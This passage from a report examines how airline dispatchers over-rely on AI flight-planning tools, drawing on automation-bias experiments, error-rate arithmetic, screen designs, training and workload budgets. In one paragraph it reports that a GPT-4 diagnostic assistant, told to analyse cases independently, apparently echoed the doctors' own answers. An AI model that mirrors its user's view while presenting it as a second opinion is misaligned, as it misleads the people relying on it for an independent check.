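Rarer failures should be harder to catch because people expect them less. Laboratory participants usually knew that the software would fail, and often saw it do so within minutes, so the 33% and 41% figures could understate the problem in dispatch.

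Other differences should make a missed problem easier to catch in dispatch than in Skitka's experiment. Skitka's gauges returned to normal after ten seconds, so a student who looked away for a moment could miss an event entirely. A misread runway closure stays in the plan for hours, and the dispatcher, the captain, a colleague or a controller may notice it. Dispatchers also have more reason to check than students did, because they are responsible for passengers and could lose their licences. But the extra time helps only if somebody looks at the plan again, and the dispatcher usually turns to the next flight after the release is signed.

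Expertise does not seem to remove the effect, judging by the pilots and controllers. Experts also sometimes keep using a tool that is failing. In an experiment that Gawron describes, participants could choose whether to let software do a simple sorting task, and a third of the pilots kept using it throughout a period when it was failing.

The exact percentages therefore shouldn't go into an airline's safety calculation. The experiments do support the weaker conclusions that people with other work to do catch fewer failures of steady, reliable software, and that they can miss a large share of them. The airline has to measure how large that share is for its own tool and dispatchers.

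### When less checking still leaves fewer errors

If better tools make people check less, it might seem that improving a tool is pointless or even dangerous. Whether it is depends on two numbers:

*uncaught errors = share of flights on which the tool errs × share of those errors the user misses*

Suppose an airline's old tool errs on 1% of flights and dispatchers catch 80% of its errors, leaving 0.2% of flights with an uncaught error. A new tool errs on only 0.1% of flights, but dispatchers are used to it being right and catch only 30% of its errors, leaving 0.07% of flights with an uncaught error. Uncaught errors have fallen by almost two-thirds, even though the dispatchers have become much more complacent.

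The table adds some other cases.

| Tool errs on | User catches | Flights with an uncaught error | Uncaught errors in 100,000 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 0.2% | 200 |
| 0.5% | 30% | 0.35% | 350 |
| 0.29% | 30% | 0.2% | about 200 |
| 0.1% | 30% | 0.07% | 70 |
| 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% | 100 |

In the second row, the new tool makes half as many errors as the old one, but more errors go uncaught because dispatchers miss 70% of them instead of 20%. The tool would have to cut its errors by more than a factor of 3.5 for the number of missed errors to fall. A modest improvement that wins people's confidence can therefore be more dangerous than a large one.

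As the last row shows, the rate of uncaught errors cannot exceed the tool's own error rate, even if dispatchers check nothing. Any tool that errs on less than 0.2% of flights would therefore leave fewer uncaught errors than the old combination. As AI models improve, more tools may fall below that rate, and an airline that rejected them because dispatchers would check less could end up with more errors.

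The calculation assumes that all errors are equally serious. A better tool may eliminate easy mistakes, such as a misspelled taxiway, but still mishandle subtle cases, such as a closure that applies only at night. If its remaining errors are on average about three times as harmful as the old tool's, its advantage disappears.

It also assumes that the error rate stays the same. Suppose the new tool errs on 1% of flights during unusual weather or after a faulty software update, while dispatchers still catch only 30% of errors. Then 0.7% of those flights have an uncaught error, 3.5 times the old rate. If such conditions affect fewer than about a fifth of all flights, the yearly total of uncaught errors is still lower than with the old tool. But the errors are now concentrated on days when dispatchers are busiest and have the fewest safe alternates to offer.

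Problems the tool was never meant to detect can also reverse the result. A dispatcher who opens a plan to check the software may notice one of these, such as an unreported crane or a captain who sounds exhausted on the phone. Suppose dispatchers used to catch 80% of these problems too, but now catch 30% because they open fewer plans and make fewer calls. If such problems affect more than 0.26% of flights, the additional ones dispatchers miss outnumber the errors the better tool has prevented, even though an airline that counts only the tool's own errors would record an improvement.

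## Designing the tool so that people still judge

The design of a tool's screens partly determines how many of its errors users miss, because it controls what a dispatcher sees first and what the dispatcher must do before accepting a plan. Several designs have helped people judge for themselves in experiments, though most of them slow users down. Other designs that sound sensible have failed in testing.

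### Recommending a plan or only analysing the situation

The designer first has to decide how far the software should go. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, separate the front end of a decision, where people work out what is happening, from the back end, where they choose what to do. Software can do a little or a lot at either end. Researchers call the combination the degree of automation. For a storm on the route, it rises like this:

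| Degree of automation | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Lowest | Shows radar and forecasts for the whole route |
| | Marks the one storm likely to block the route |
| | Lists a northern and a southern detour |
| | Recommends the northern detour |
| Highest | Files the northern detour unless the dispatcher objects |

A higher degree of automation helps more when it is right and does more harm when it is wrong, a pattern called the lumberjack effect. In the robotic-arm experiment that Wickens describes, some participants steered the arm themselves while a line on the screen showed the path to follow. The line improved their performance, though less than an autopilot did. When the software received wrong coordinates, the line did little harm compared with steering unaided, while the autopilot did much more.

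Wrong recommendations can greatly reduce even specialists' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On the mammograms with wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. These figures indicate how strongly a suggestion can influence an expert, but they don't measure how often a planning tool would mislead a dispatcher, because a good tool errs far less often.

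These results and the icing experiment, in which wrong commands hurt pilots' performance more than wrong status reports, favour tools that analyse. But a tool that only analyses gives up benefits such as pointing pilots to the faster side of a storm, as the computer did in the 1994 rerouting experiment. A reasonable compromise is for the tool to make recommendations where it has all the relevant facts and a mistake costs only money, such as a small change of cruising altitude. Where safety depends on something the software handles badly, such as predicting whether a gap between storms will stay open, the tool should present its analysis first.

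### Committing to a view before seeing the advice

A tool can withhold its recommended plan until the dispatcher has chosen one, so that the recommendation does not shape the dispatcher's first look at the weather.

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this with trainee teachers in China. They read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group of 80 answered before seeing AI-written advice and could then revise their answers, while another 80 saw the advice first. Half the advice was deliberately misleading.

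When the advice was misleading, the odds of a correct final answer were 1.9 times as high for those who judged first. If half of the advice-first group had been right, about 66% of the judge-first group would have been right. When the advice was good, the odds were slightly lower for those who judged first (a ratio of 0.82), but the difference was not statistically significant. The true effect could range from a sizeable loss to a small gain.

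That possible loss matters for a tool that is usually right. Suppose people who see the advice first answer correctly 80% of the time when it is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. By Yan's ratios, judging first would lower their accuracy by about 3 percentage points when the tool is right and raise it by about 16 when the tool is wrong. If all errors were equally serious, judging first would be worthwhile only if the tool erred in more than about one case in six. If the tool erred in 1% of cases, the errors prevented would have to be about 20 times as harmful as the errors added for the step to be worthwhile. An airline should therefore reserve this step for decisions in which a bad plan could endanger the flight.

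A trial with a more accurate AI found little benefit from judging first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US doctors difficult diagnostic cases and an assistant built on GPT-4. Doctors who consulted the assistant from the start scored 85%, and those who first answered alone scored 82%, a difference that chance could explain. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored about 9 points higher. Judging first took 57 seconds longer per case, or 92 seconds when the researchers excluded doctors who had not followed the procedure. At 90 seconds for each of 15 flagged flights, a dispatcher would spend more than 20 minutes a shift on this step.

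The trial also exposed a design fault. The doctors pasted their own answers into the assistant, which had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. In the transcripts, its analysis seemed to follow the doctors' answers anyway. A planning tool should therefore compute and store its plan before the dispatcher enters anything, because it may otherwise repeat the dispatcher's mistake as a second opinion.

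Even people who judge before seeing the AI's advice give it considerable weight. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts moved on average about half the distance from their own initial estimate to the AI's, and the AI's influence grew under time pressure. The order still matters. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI product summaries swayed people more when they appeared before other customers' reviews than after.

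If the tool hides its plan until the dispatcher picks a route, a busy dispatcher will probably click on any route just to see the plan.

### Critiquing the dispatcher's plan

*Introducing expert critiquing systems* (Hagglund, 1993) describes critiquing systems, in which the user first proposes a course of action and the software then points out risks, improvements and alternatives. If a dispatcher planned to pass south of a storm, the software might show that headwinds on that side would add 8 minutes.

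In 1999 Stephanie Guerlain, Philip Smith and colleagues tested this approach with medical technologists who were identifying antibodies in blood samples. Some used software that critiqued their work, and others used the same software with the critiques switched off. Those who received critiques made no wrong identifications in the cases the software was built to handle, while some in the other group did. The critiques also helped in a case the software was not fully competent to handle.

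That last result is the main reason to consider critiquing tools for dispatch. In a situation its designers did not anticipate, a recommending tool may give the user a bad plan, while a critiquing tool may add nothing useful but still leave the user with a plan based on the evidence. However, blood tests have definite answers and set procedures, so software can recognise a mistake in them more easily than in a route around a storm.

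Critiquing takes the most time of any design here, because the dispatcher has to make a plan before the software can review it. No dispatcher could plan 45 flights from scratch, so critiquing suits the few flights that the software flags. The likely failure is that dispatchers treat a lack of criticism as approval. Software that checks only fuel, weather and runways, for example, will not warn them about an overcrowded alternate.

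### Helping pilots reason towards a diversion

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tried to support people while they were still working from the facts to a decision, which the paper calls reasoning forward. A recommendation encourages people to reason backward, starting from an answer and checking whether anything is wrong with it.

Researchers built a tool that helps pilots choose an airport when they cannot reach their destination, and tested four versions with 32 professional pilots, eight per version. All versions had a map and a table of nearby airports with runways, weather, flight time and remaining fuel. The first had no AI. The second recommended up to three airports in an emergency. The third gave continuous hints, marking possible problems at nearby airports in yellow or red even during normal flight, but never recommended an airport. The fourth gave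 hints in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

Every pilot flew three simulated situations: an engine failure, a passenger's heart attack and the closure of Hamburg airport. For the closure, the tool recommended Hanover, the usual alternate, but it did not account for the many other Hamburg-bound flights that would also divert there. The researchers counted the pilots who chose Hanover without considering that traffic.

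| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Average time saved in the engine failure, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 | |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

Only the version with recommendations alone differed significantly from the one without AI (one-sided p = 0.02). This supports the conclusion that recommendations narrow what pilots consider, but it is weaker evidence that hints solve the problem. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as wide as that between 6 and 3 about 31% of the time.

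The hints also biased pilots. Runways at Berlin and some other airports were slightly wet, which pilots considered harmless, but the tool marked this in red. Pilots without AI barely commented on the wet runways. Several who saw the red marks found them hard to ignore, and one said they were the reason for looking at Hanover. Even a tool that only analyses can therefore push people towards a choice through its colours and limits.

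The hints did not slow pilots down, and pilots with recommendations alone were no faster. During the heart attack, pilots with both hints and recommendations decided 82 seconds sooner on average than those with recommendations alone, although the evidence was weak (p = 0.07). Many had already picked out Casablanca as an emergency destination during normal flight, and the recommendation confirmed their choice. Pilots who had only the recommendation had to check it from scratch. The preparation helped less in the engine failure, because the pilots spent several minutes dealing with the engine and the aircraft had moved on by then. A dispatcher who returns to a flight after a long phone call would have the same difficulty.

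Thirty of the 32 pilots most valued the quick overview of the information, which even the version without AI provided. Some wanted recommendations to appear only after they had made up their own minds. One compared this to working with a first officer, who may simply agree if the captain names an airport first.

In an emergency, pilots may need an overview more than instructions. On 4 November 2010, an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 broke apart after take-off from Singapore and damaged many other systems. Mosier and colleagues describe how the crew spent a long time on the actions listed by the aircraft's alerting system, which often required them to repeat steps while a fuel leak put the aircraft further out of balance. They eventually set the list aside, figured out what still worked, and landed safely. When a flight is in trouble, a dispatcher's screen should likewise show which airports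 and routes remain usable as well as what has gone wrong.

### Showing confidence case by case

A tool that is right 95% of the time overall may be highly reliable for one flight and unreliable for the next. If dispatchers know only the overall figure, they cannot tell which recommendations to check more closely.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether it helps to show pilots how a decision aid's confidence changes. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that used a neural network to detect ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw continually updated information about its confidence. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, were more likely to reverse their response when it was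 not working, and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

This is good evidence that pilots can use such information, but they had an advantage over dispatchers because they could feel the aircraft respond within seconds and change course. A dispatcher may wait hours to learn whether a gap between storms stayed open.

A confidence figure is quick to read, but it is useful only if it is accurate. Of 200 recommendations marked 90% confident, about 20 should prove wrong. If 50 do, the display encourages dispatchers to trust the tool too much. A model can also assign high confidence to a wrong answer, as it might with the height of the misread crane.

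The display must also make clear what a confidence figure refers to. Software can report 99% confidence that it has found the shortest route through a gap, but the dispatcher needs to know that there is a 30% chance the gap will close.

People can also learn a tool's weak points without a display. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of British air traffic controllers, found that controllers work safely with imperfect tools because they know where each one is unreliable and how to work around it. They learn this from daily use and from colleagues. But an AI supplier may update its model every few months, which can change the weak points, so dispatchers need to know about each update.

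### Explanations, sources and what the tool left out

There is little experimental evidence that explanations help users spot bad recommendations, although designers often add them for that purpose. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task alone.

Other results suggest that explanations mainly make advice more persuasive. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations improved accuracy by leading people to accept more of the correct advice, but did not help them reject the wrong advice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), written explanations and bar charts persuaded more people to switch to correct advice, but mainly those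 who had not used AI before. These new users also switched to wrong advice more often than experienced users did (40% against 32%).

More persuasive advice is still useful when it is nearly always right, but adding explanations is the wrong way for an airline to catch the tool's rare errors.

Showing the underlying data has worked better. Wickens reports an experiment with 48 people who had worked in air traffic control. An aid recommended manoeuvres to keep aircraft apart and was right for several sessions, then directed one aircraft into the path of another. Half the participants had an extra display that plotted the aircraft's altitudes in a side view, which an ordinary radar screen does not do. The display slightly improved their routine performance and greatly reduced the harm from the aid's first failure.

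Wickens argues that this kind of transparency could offer a "free lunch", keeping the benefits of a high degree of automation while reducing its drawbacks. The claim is plausible but goes beyond what the experiment showed. The display gave controllers a view they had previously lacked, which might have helped them with any aid or with none. The experiment also did not test what happens when an aid that only analyses information fails, and Wickens notes that the full comparison has yet to be done.

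For a dispatcher, the equivalent is the weather along the route and the original text of the notice beside the tool's interpretation. Comparing "55 metres" with "55 feet" takes seconds, far less time than checking the take-off again by hand, so it meets the condition in the five studies. Reading a paragraph on why the software recommends a route does not meet that condition. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a display for controllers that draws an AI agent's plan on the radar picture and circles the aircraft relevant to it. The controller could then spot an aircraft the agent had overlooked, because it would have no circle.

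The pilots in the diversion experiment were more interested in what the tool had taken into account than in how it worked. Seventeen of the 32 asked questions such as whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. But a general warning about the tool's limits was not enough. The researchers told every pilot beforehand that the AI ignored anything missing from the table, which did not include traffic. Six of the eight pilots who received recommendations still overlooked traffic.

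The screen should show what the tool has not checked when that could affect the decision, for example "Not checked: other Hamburg flights diverting to Hanover." People can read such a line in seconds, but they will stop reading it if the same ten items appear on every flight. It also covers only the gaps that the designers know about.

### Requiring a reason or a pause

Some tools make users think before they can accept a plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two prompts designed to do this with 214 people reviewing AI plans and drafts for writing tasks. Three of the five tasks contained a planted error. One prompt asked people to identify the assumptions behind the plan, and the other asked what would happen if a step changed. Some participants answered both, and a control group answered neither.

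People prompted to consider the assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts. The difference was significant compared with the "what if" prompt but not compared with no prompt. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, however, the assumptions prompt lowered the odds of a correct judgement to less than half the odds with no prompt. The experiment therefore gives no firm reason to add either prompt. Participants rated the "what if" prompt as more helpful, although it did worse in the unadjusted comparison, so a designer should not choose prompts based on a user survey.

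Earlier studies found that forced reflection reduced overreliance, though users often disliked it. But *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such measures did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

A 30-second pause on each of 45 flights would take more than 22 minutes a shift, and most of that time would be spent on sound plans. A pause also doesn't by itself direct dispatchers' attention to the evidence, because they can work on another flight while they wait.

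Flyways prompts dispatchers for a reason when they reject a suggestion, so rejecting a route takes more work than accepting one. For important decisions, a fairer design would prompt for a reason either way and let dispatchers give it with one click, from specific choices such as "wider margin from storm" or "alternate stays open".

### Cross-checks that can disagree

A second check helps most when it fails on different cases from the first. Suppose two programs each miss 10% of problems. If their misses are independent, 1% of problems get past both. But if half of each program's misses come from an error in a database they share, more than 5% of problems get past both.

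*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye screening, points out that further review can correct the AI's errors only when the human readers do not share them. A planning tool therefore needs cross-checks that draw on separate sources, such as the dispatchers' and crews' separate runway lengths at Melbourne. Asking a language model to check its own reading is a weaker check.

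How the screen presents the result also affects how much people rely on the AI. In their used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues showed some participants the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. People followed the AI more when the two conclusions agreed, although its advice was no more accurate in those cases. When the conclusions disagreed, people's decisions did not change.

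A row of green ticks for weather, fuel and runways could have the same effect on a dispatcher. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate results only when they conflict, and stating what the conflict means for the advice. A dispatch warning might read, "The notice and the airport database give different runway lengths. Do not use the take-off result until you have confirmed one." This adds a delay of a few minutes whenever the sources disagree. If outdated databases cause most of the conflicts, dispatchers will learn to dismiss the warning.

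### One flagged flight, redesigned

Suppose the evening flight from Seattle to Chicago is due to leave in 90 minutes. A line of storms lies across the route, with a gap that has a 15% chance of closing. Flying through the gap adds no time if it stays open and 40 minutes if it closes, while a detour always adds 8 minutes. The flight should reach Chicago at 03:20 UTC and could reach its alternate at 03:50. The alternate's only suitable runway closes for the night at 04:15.

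A conventional screen might mark the flight "warning" and recommend flying through the gap and keeping the alternate, with an "accept" button. If the gap closes, the flight could not reach the alternate until 04:30, 15 minutes after its runway shuts. Yet each part of the plan looks reasonable separately, because the gap has the lower average delay, at 6 minutes (15% of 40), and the alternate's runway is open at the planned time.

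The redesigned tool calculates its plan in advance but keeps it hidden. The dispatcher first sees the two problems on one timeline. It shows when the flight would reach the alternate with the gap open and with it closed, next to the runway's closing time in UTC and local time. The map clearly labels current radar and forecasts, because some pilots in the 1994 experiment planned from the wrong one. The screen shows the notice's original text, number and time of issue beside the software's interpretation of it. One line lists what the tool has not checked for this flight, such as how many other flights have named the same alternate. Red appears only where a limit would rule out a plan. The screen lists possible alternates by distance, with no preferred one at the top.

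The dispatcher then chooses whether to route the flight through the gap or around the storms, and whether to keep or change the alternate. This takes perhaps 30 seconds, and the dispatcher doesn't have to give a written reason. The software checks the choices and points out any problem, such as too little fuel.

The tool's plan appears only then, next to the dispatcher's and in the same format. In this case the dispatcher has chosen the detour and an alternate 15 minutes farther away whose runway stays open all night. The table adds a third option for comparison and uses an assumed fuel burn of 40 kg a minute.

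| | Tool's plan: gap, same alternate | Detour, same alternate | Dispatcher's plan: detour, new alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average delay | 6 minutes | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Arrival at the alternate if the gap closes | 04:30 | 03:58 | 04:13 |
| Runway at that time | Closed | Open for 17 more minutes | Open |
| Extra fuel to cover the delay and any longer trip to the alternate | 1,600 kg | 320 kg | 920 kg |

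Putting every plan through the same tests makes it harder to judge an alternative more strictly than the recommendation, as some pilots did in 1994. Here the tool's plan saves 2 minutes on average but has no usable alternate if the gap closes. Keeping the old alternate with the detour would save 600 kg of fuel, but 20 minutes of holding at Chicago would use up the margin. If the dispatcher now switches to the tool's plan, or keeps a plan that the software has criticised, the screen prompts the dispatcher for a one-click reason.

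Once an airline finds this fault, it should correct the software so that it never proposes such a plan again. The screen is meant for other combinations that nobody has anticipated.

The procedure also needs a way to skip the first step. If the aircraft is already in the air and ten minutes from the storm, the tool should immediately show its plan and the chance that the gap will close. Before departure, a dispatcher with several urgent flights should be able to reveal the plan early, and the software should record that they did. If the full procedure takes a minute per flagged flight, it would take 15 minutes on a shift with 15 flags. On a stormy shift with 64 flags, it would take over an hour, so the airline would have to limit the procedure to flights where the weather or the alternate could affect safety.

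## Training, workload and keeping skills

The redesigned screen helps only if the dispatcher has a spare minute for each flagged flight and can plan the flight without the software. An airline influences both through its training, the number of flights it assigns to each desk, and how often its dispatchers plan without the software.

### Warnings, instructions and practice

The easiest measure is to tell people that the tool can be wrong. In the experiment that compared students working alone with students working in pairs, Skitka also tested three kinds of instruction. One group was told that they could verify the aid's directions against the gauges and the map, and the other two were told that they must. The third group also learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. The aid then gave six wrong directions.

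| Training | Wrong directions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Could verify | 3.84 |
| Must verify | 3.31 |
| Must verify, and learned about the two errors | 2.59 |

The order to verify made no significant difference by itself, and neither did the word "Verify", which half the crews saw beside every direction. Explaining the errors led people to follow a third fewer wrong directions, but they still followed 43% of them. None of the instructions reduced omission errors, perhaps because a warning about bad advice is easiest to apply when there is advice on the screen.

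Although the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training does not prevent automation bias, an airline could still find a one-third reduction worth an hour of classroom time. Simple practice helps less because a reliable tool rarely fails during practice. A course in which every plan turns out to be right may even teach dispatchers that checking is unnecessary.

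### Training with a tool that fails

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared only warning people about failures with also letting them experience some. Twenty-three engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned everyone that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During an hour of training, the aid worked perfectly for about half the students. For the others, it failed to report two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected.

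In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one. It later missed another, and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

| | Only warned | Experienced misses in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

The students who had experienced misses looked up about a third more information while the aid reported no faults than those who had only been warned. By the second missed fault the groups were almost equal, presumably because the warned students had by then seen a failure too.

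The training did not help the students reject the wrong diagnosis, which 74% of them followed, at about the same rate in both groups. A fifth of those who followed it had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) exposed some participants to wrong diagnoses from the aid during training and only warned others about them. Those who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly. But they report that earlier data from the same laboratory suggest such training does not make people monitor the system more closely when the aid raises no alarm.

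A dispatcher who has seen the tool miss a runway closure in training may be no better at questioning its routes. The course needs an example of each function failing that dispatchers rely on, such as an unflagged closure, a crane height in the wrong unit, a route between two growing storms, and an alternate airport that ten other flights have also named. An airline can build these examples from past flights and run them at a practice desk, where nobody can release a faulty plan to a real flight.

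The students took the test on the same day as the training, so how long the benefit lasts is uncertain. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that failures affect people's later behaviour more strongly than correct results do. That is encouraging, but a dispatcher with a good tool may see weeks of correct plans between errors. The training aid missed a fifth of all faults. Dispatchers who expected that rate at work might waste time checking sound plans or ignore good advice, so the instructor should tell them how often the real tool fails.

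In variable-priority training, people practise several tasks together while the instructor changes which one matters most, so that they learn to shift their attention deliberately. A dispatcher might prioritise new alerts for ten minutes, then unflagged flights for the next ten. The method suits complacency because complacency arises when tasks compete for attention. However, dispatchers could become better at managing several tasks without catching more errors, so an airline that tries the training should count how many planted errors they catch afterwards.

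### Accountability and a second person

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told students which part of their work they would be held accountable for. Those accountable for their overall performance or decision accuracy showed less automation bias. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect from imposed accountability in the earlier experiment with professional pilots.

The instruction may have added little because pilots already answer for their decisions. US dispatchers do too, since they sign every release, so reminding them of their responsibility may matter less than what the airline measures. If managers review only flights planned per shift and clicks per dispatch, they hold dispatchers accountable for speed. Reviewing the quality of a few decisions each month would also hold them accountable for accuracy.

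Adding a second person reduced neither omission nor commission errors in Skitka's experiment, but both partners relied on the same aid. An airline could instead give the checker a separate source and a specific question. For example, a colleague could read the original notices for the destination and alternates before seeing the plan. At five minutes each, checking 45 flights would take 225 minutes, so most airlines could do this only for selected flights.

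### How much time is left for checking

Training cannot help a dispatcher who has no time to check the planning tool's output. In the 1993 experiment, people missed many of the software's failures only when they had other tasks. An airline that uses a planning tool to give each dispatcher more flights may therefore reduce the attention it relies on to catch the tool's errors.

In an invented eight-hour shift, breaks and handovers take an hour. Each flight needs 3 minutes of routine release work and 2 minutes of calls and messages, or 4 on a storm day. The tool flags 2 flights in 15 on a normal day and 6 in 15 on a storm day, and each flagged flight takes another 8 minutes. The dispatcher can use the remaining time to check unflagged plans against the weather and the notices.

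| Minutes | 45 flights, normal | 45 flights, storm | 60 flights, normal | 60 flights, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks and handovers | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Routine release work | 135 | 135 | 180 | 180 |
| Calls and messages | 90 | 180 | 120 | 240 |
| Flagged flights | 48 | 144 | 64 | 192 |
| Total | 333 | 519 | 424 | 672 |
| Left from 480 | 147 | 39 short | 56 | 192 short |
| Left per unflagged flight | 3.8 | None | 1.1 | None |

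When a dispatcher's workload rises by a third, from 45 flights to 60, the time available to check each unflagged flight falls by 71%. The other work has deadlines or people waiting for it, so the extra time it needs comes entirely from checking. The airline would probably regard the change as a success, because the dispatcher still finishes a normal shift with 56 minutes to spare.

On the storm day, even the dispatcher with 45 flights is 39 minutes short before checking any unflagged plans. The dispatcher has to skip some work, and the unflagged flights are the easiest to skip because nobody calls to complain about them. To give those flights the usual 3.8 minutes each, the airline would have to limit the desk to 33 flights or provide about one relief dispatcher for every three desks.

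The daily totals also don't show busy periods within a normal shift. If the work for 15 flights falls within the same 90 minutes and two are flagged, the routine work, calls and flags take 91 minutes. Spare time later in the shift can't be used for flights that have already left.

Even people with spare time may not check flights, because some come to feel that the software has taken over that responsibility. The airline can make checking an explicit task by assigning, say, six unflagged flights per shift for a full review. At ten minutes each, the reviews take an hour, which fits into a normal shift with 45 flights but not into one with 60.

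An airline would have to time the work at its own desks to fill in such a budget. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Airline Operational Control Centers* (Akhtar, 2026) gives 20–40 minutes for preparing a long-haul plan by traditional methods, and 10–20 active flights per dispatcher. Akhtar is a licensed dispatcher, but presents the comparison between traditional and AI-supported dispatch as illustrative and did not measure it at any airline, so the figures should not go into a staffing calculation. Akhtar still shares the concern behind the budget, that a risk the tool misses may get less scrutiny than it did before.

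### What automation does to pilots' skills

To recognise a bad plan, a dispatcher needs skill as well as time. The best evidence on how well such skills last comes from pilots. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged about 17,800 hours of flying, nearly three-quarters of it in aircraft with a computer that manages the route.

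The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, although only two said they at least sometimes practised without the autopilot and the display that shows pilots how to steer. Their navigation was worse. Without the route computer, only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and the climb after an abandoned landing without a significant error.

Nearly all the pilots could still operate the older radio equipment. Their more serious errors came from losing track of where they were and what came next. Four did not set the final approach course printed on their chart, and seven were at least 2 nautical miles off in judging the point for abandoning the approach.

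The researchers also introduced instrument faults and switched off the warnings that would have identified them. When an altimeter gave a false reading, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 compared the reading with the other altimeters. Twelve strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. A dispatcher might similarly notice an odd fuel figure without working out which input caused it.

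About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time with the route computer and 5% of the time without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots lose their thinking skills unless they actively follow what the automation is doing.

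That explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it. Inattention during the test could have caused the errors without any earlier loss of skill. The researchers also had no scores from before the pilots began using automation, so they could identify the pilots' weaknesses but not measure how much skill they had lost.

Pilots who said their airline's refresher training covered puzzling instrument readings handled the faults no better than other pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. Failure training for dispatchers could have the same weakness if the instructor inserts the same misread closure every year.

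### Flight planning and professional judgement

None of these training and skill experiments measured dispatchers, and Akhtar describes research on how dispatchers work with AI as particularly sparse. *Cognitive skill degradation* (Volz, 2018) examined the task closest to dispatchers' work, flight planning. Volz interviewed six pilots, who thought that calculation and estimation skills would fade without practice. Volz then taught students with no flying experience to work out headings, speeds, distances and fuel on a circular slide rule until they answered every practice question correctly.

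The students planned by hand in the first session and again in the last, eight weeks later. In the three sessions in between, one group kept using the slide rule, another used software, and a third alternated between the two. Forty-six students finished the experiment.

| Method in the middle sessions | Correct in the first session | Correct in the last session | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
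| Slide rule | 70% | 50% | 20 |
| Alternating | 83% | 47% | 36 |
| Software | 77% | 37% | 40 |

The software group lost significantly more skill than the slide-rule group, which suggests that planning with software is a poor substitute for manual practice. The result does not show that software actively damages skill, because the software group had gone eight weeks without manual practice and the slide-rule group only two.

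The alternating group's results suggest that an occasional "manual day" at an airline may not preserve dispatchers' skills. One manual session in the middle did not clearly protect the students' skills, and their scores fell almost as far as those of the software group. However, the students were beginners, and Volz gave them no feedback between sessions, so they may have repeated their mistakes. Experienced dispatchers who compared their plans with a correct one might keep much more of their skill.

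Dispatchers still need to notice when a number looks wrong. The Seattle to Chicago flight needed fuel for nearly five hours. A dispatcher who can estimate that from the flight time, the alternate and the reserve will question a plan with fuel for only four hours. The estimate takes less than a minute, though it would not catch an error of a few per cent.

A study of colonoscopies suggests that experienced specialists can get worse at unaided work within months of starting to use AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined procedures at four Polish centres before and after doctors there began using AI to find growths called adenomas. In procedures done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may also have contributed to the drop. Neither this study nor the cockpit experiment shows how quickly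 skills would return with practice.

The level of automation may also matter. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that people had trouble returning to manual work after using the most automated of the aids tested. This suggests that an airline switching from software that lists routes to software that files them should increase manual practice at the same time.

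### Returning to manual work

Periods of manual work may also help operators monitor automation. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had software monitor the engine gauges in a flight simulation, gave the task to participants for ten minutes, and then returned it to the software. Participants caught significantly more of the software's failures after the manual period than before it.

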